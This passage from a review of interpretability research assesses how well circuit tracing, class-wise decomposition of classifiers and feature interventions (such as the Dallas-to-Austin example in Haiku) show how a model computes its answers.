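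These experiments set removed nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues instead froze them at their average activation, which might give larger but more faithful circuits. The results are also evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. For instance, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's tests of single weights don't involve searching for circuits.

Tracing circuits may not always require sparse training or learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used these neurons to trace circuits.

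### Splitting a classifier by class

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a known decomposition. The paper distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides up a network's neurons or weights, from semantic decomposition, which also preserves the network's behaviour. It defines behaviour by the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can alter the predicted class. Two classifiers can be equally accurate overall but have different decision boundaries.

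Their method makes a smaller network for each class by removing half of the original network's units, then combines the smaller networks' scores to choose a class. A decomposition has to meet three conditions:

- It disagrees with the original network on at most 10% of inputs near the boundary, with an allowance for sampling error. These are the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores.
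- No two of the smaller networks have an overlap above 0.5. Overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses.
- Each smaller network leaves out at least 30% of the original.

| Model | Task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a language transformer | DBPedia, 14 topics | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT | AG News, 4 topics | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fail |
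| ResNet, a convolutional image network | CIFAR-10 images | Too high | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT, an image transformer | CIFAR-10 images | Too high | Within the limit | Fail |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries and that vision models often don't. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because BERT failed one of its two tasks and both vision models used the same set of images.

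The overlap condition is also easy to meet. Two networks that each kept a random 50 of 100 units would share about 25 and use about 75 between them, for an overlap of 0.33. The overlaps for BERT are slightly higher than this, so they don't show that each class has its own specialised units. The condition does rule out extreme cases, such as the networks that the pruning method Wanda produced on DBPedia. These disagreed with the original on only 1% of inputs near the boundary, but their overlap was 0.99.

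A more basic limitation is that the parts correspond to classes, not to steps in a computation. Each smaller network could contain all the intermediate steps. Passing the check therefore doesn't show which intermediate quantities are recoverable, whether the output depends on them, or how they are arranged.

### Partial substitutes for a known answer

Sub-tasks with known algorithms are most useful for showing that a quantity is recoverable. In the addition example, the plots show which features track particular last digits or sums, and researchers can then look for those features elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and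 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Unlike recovery alone, this swap shows that the model's output depends on the feature, even when the text doesn't pose an addition problem.

Researchers who make predictions in advance can't adjust their explanation to fit the result. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions. Gao and colleagues used their list-nesting circuit to predict that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and it did. This mistake is evidence that the output depends on an average count of opening brackets. It is weaker evidence about how the computation is arranged, because a model that computed the same average differently would make the same mistake.

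Intervening on the features in a drawn graph gives the most direct evidence that the model uses them. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph leads from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so its answer depends on which state is represented in the intermediate step.

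Interventions can also support claims about arrangement. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, as expected from the graph. But some of this agreement can be automatic, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces effects on features before that layer to match the graph's direct edges. They therefore consider changes in the model's final output the most important evidence. The model also seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path through Texas.

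Longer chains of steps have less support than single steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both the original model and the corrected substitute. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

The published graphs also come from the more successful attempts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the steps they highlight are only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
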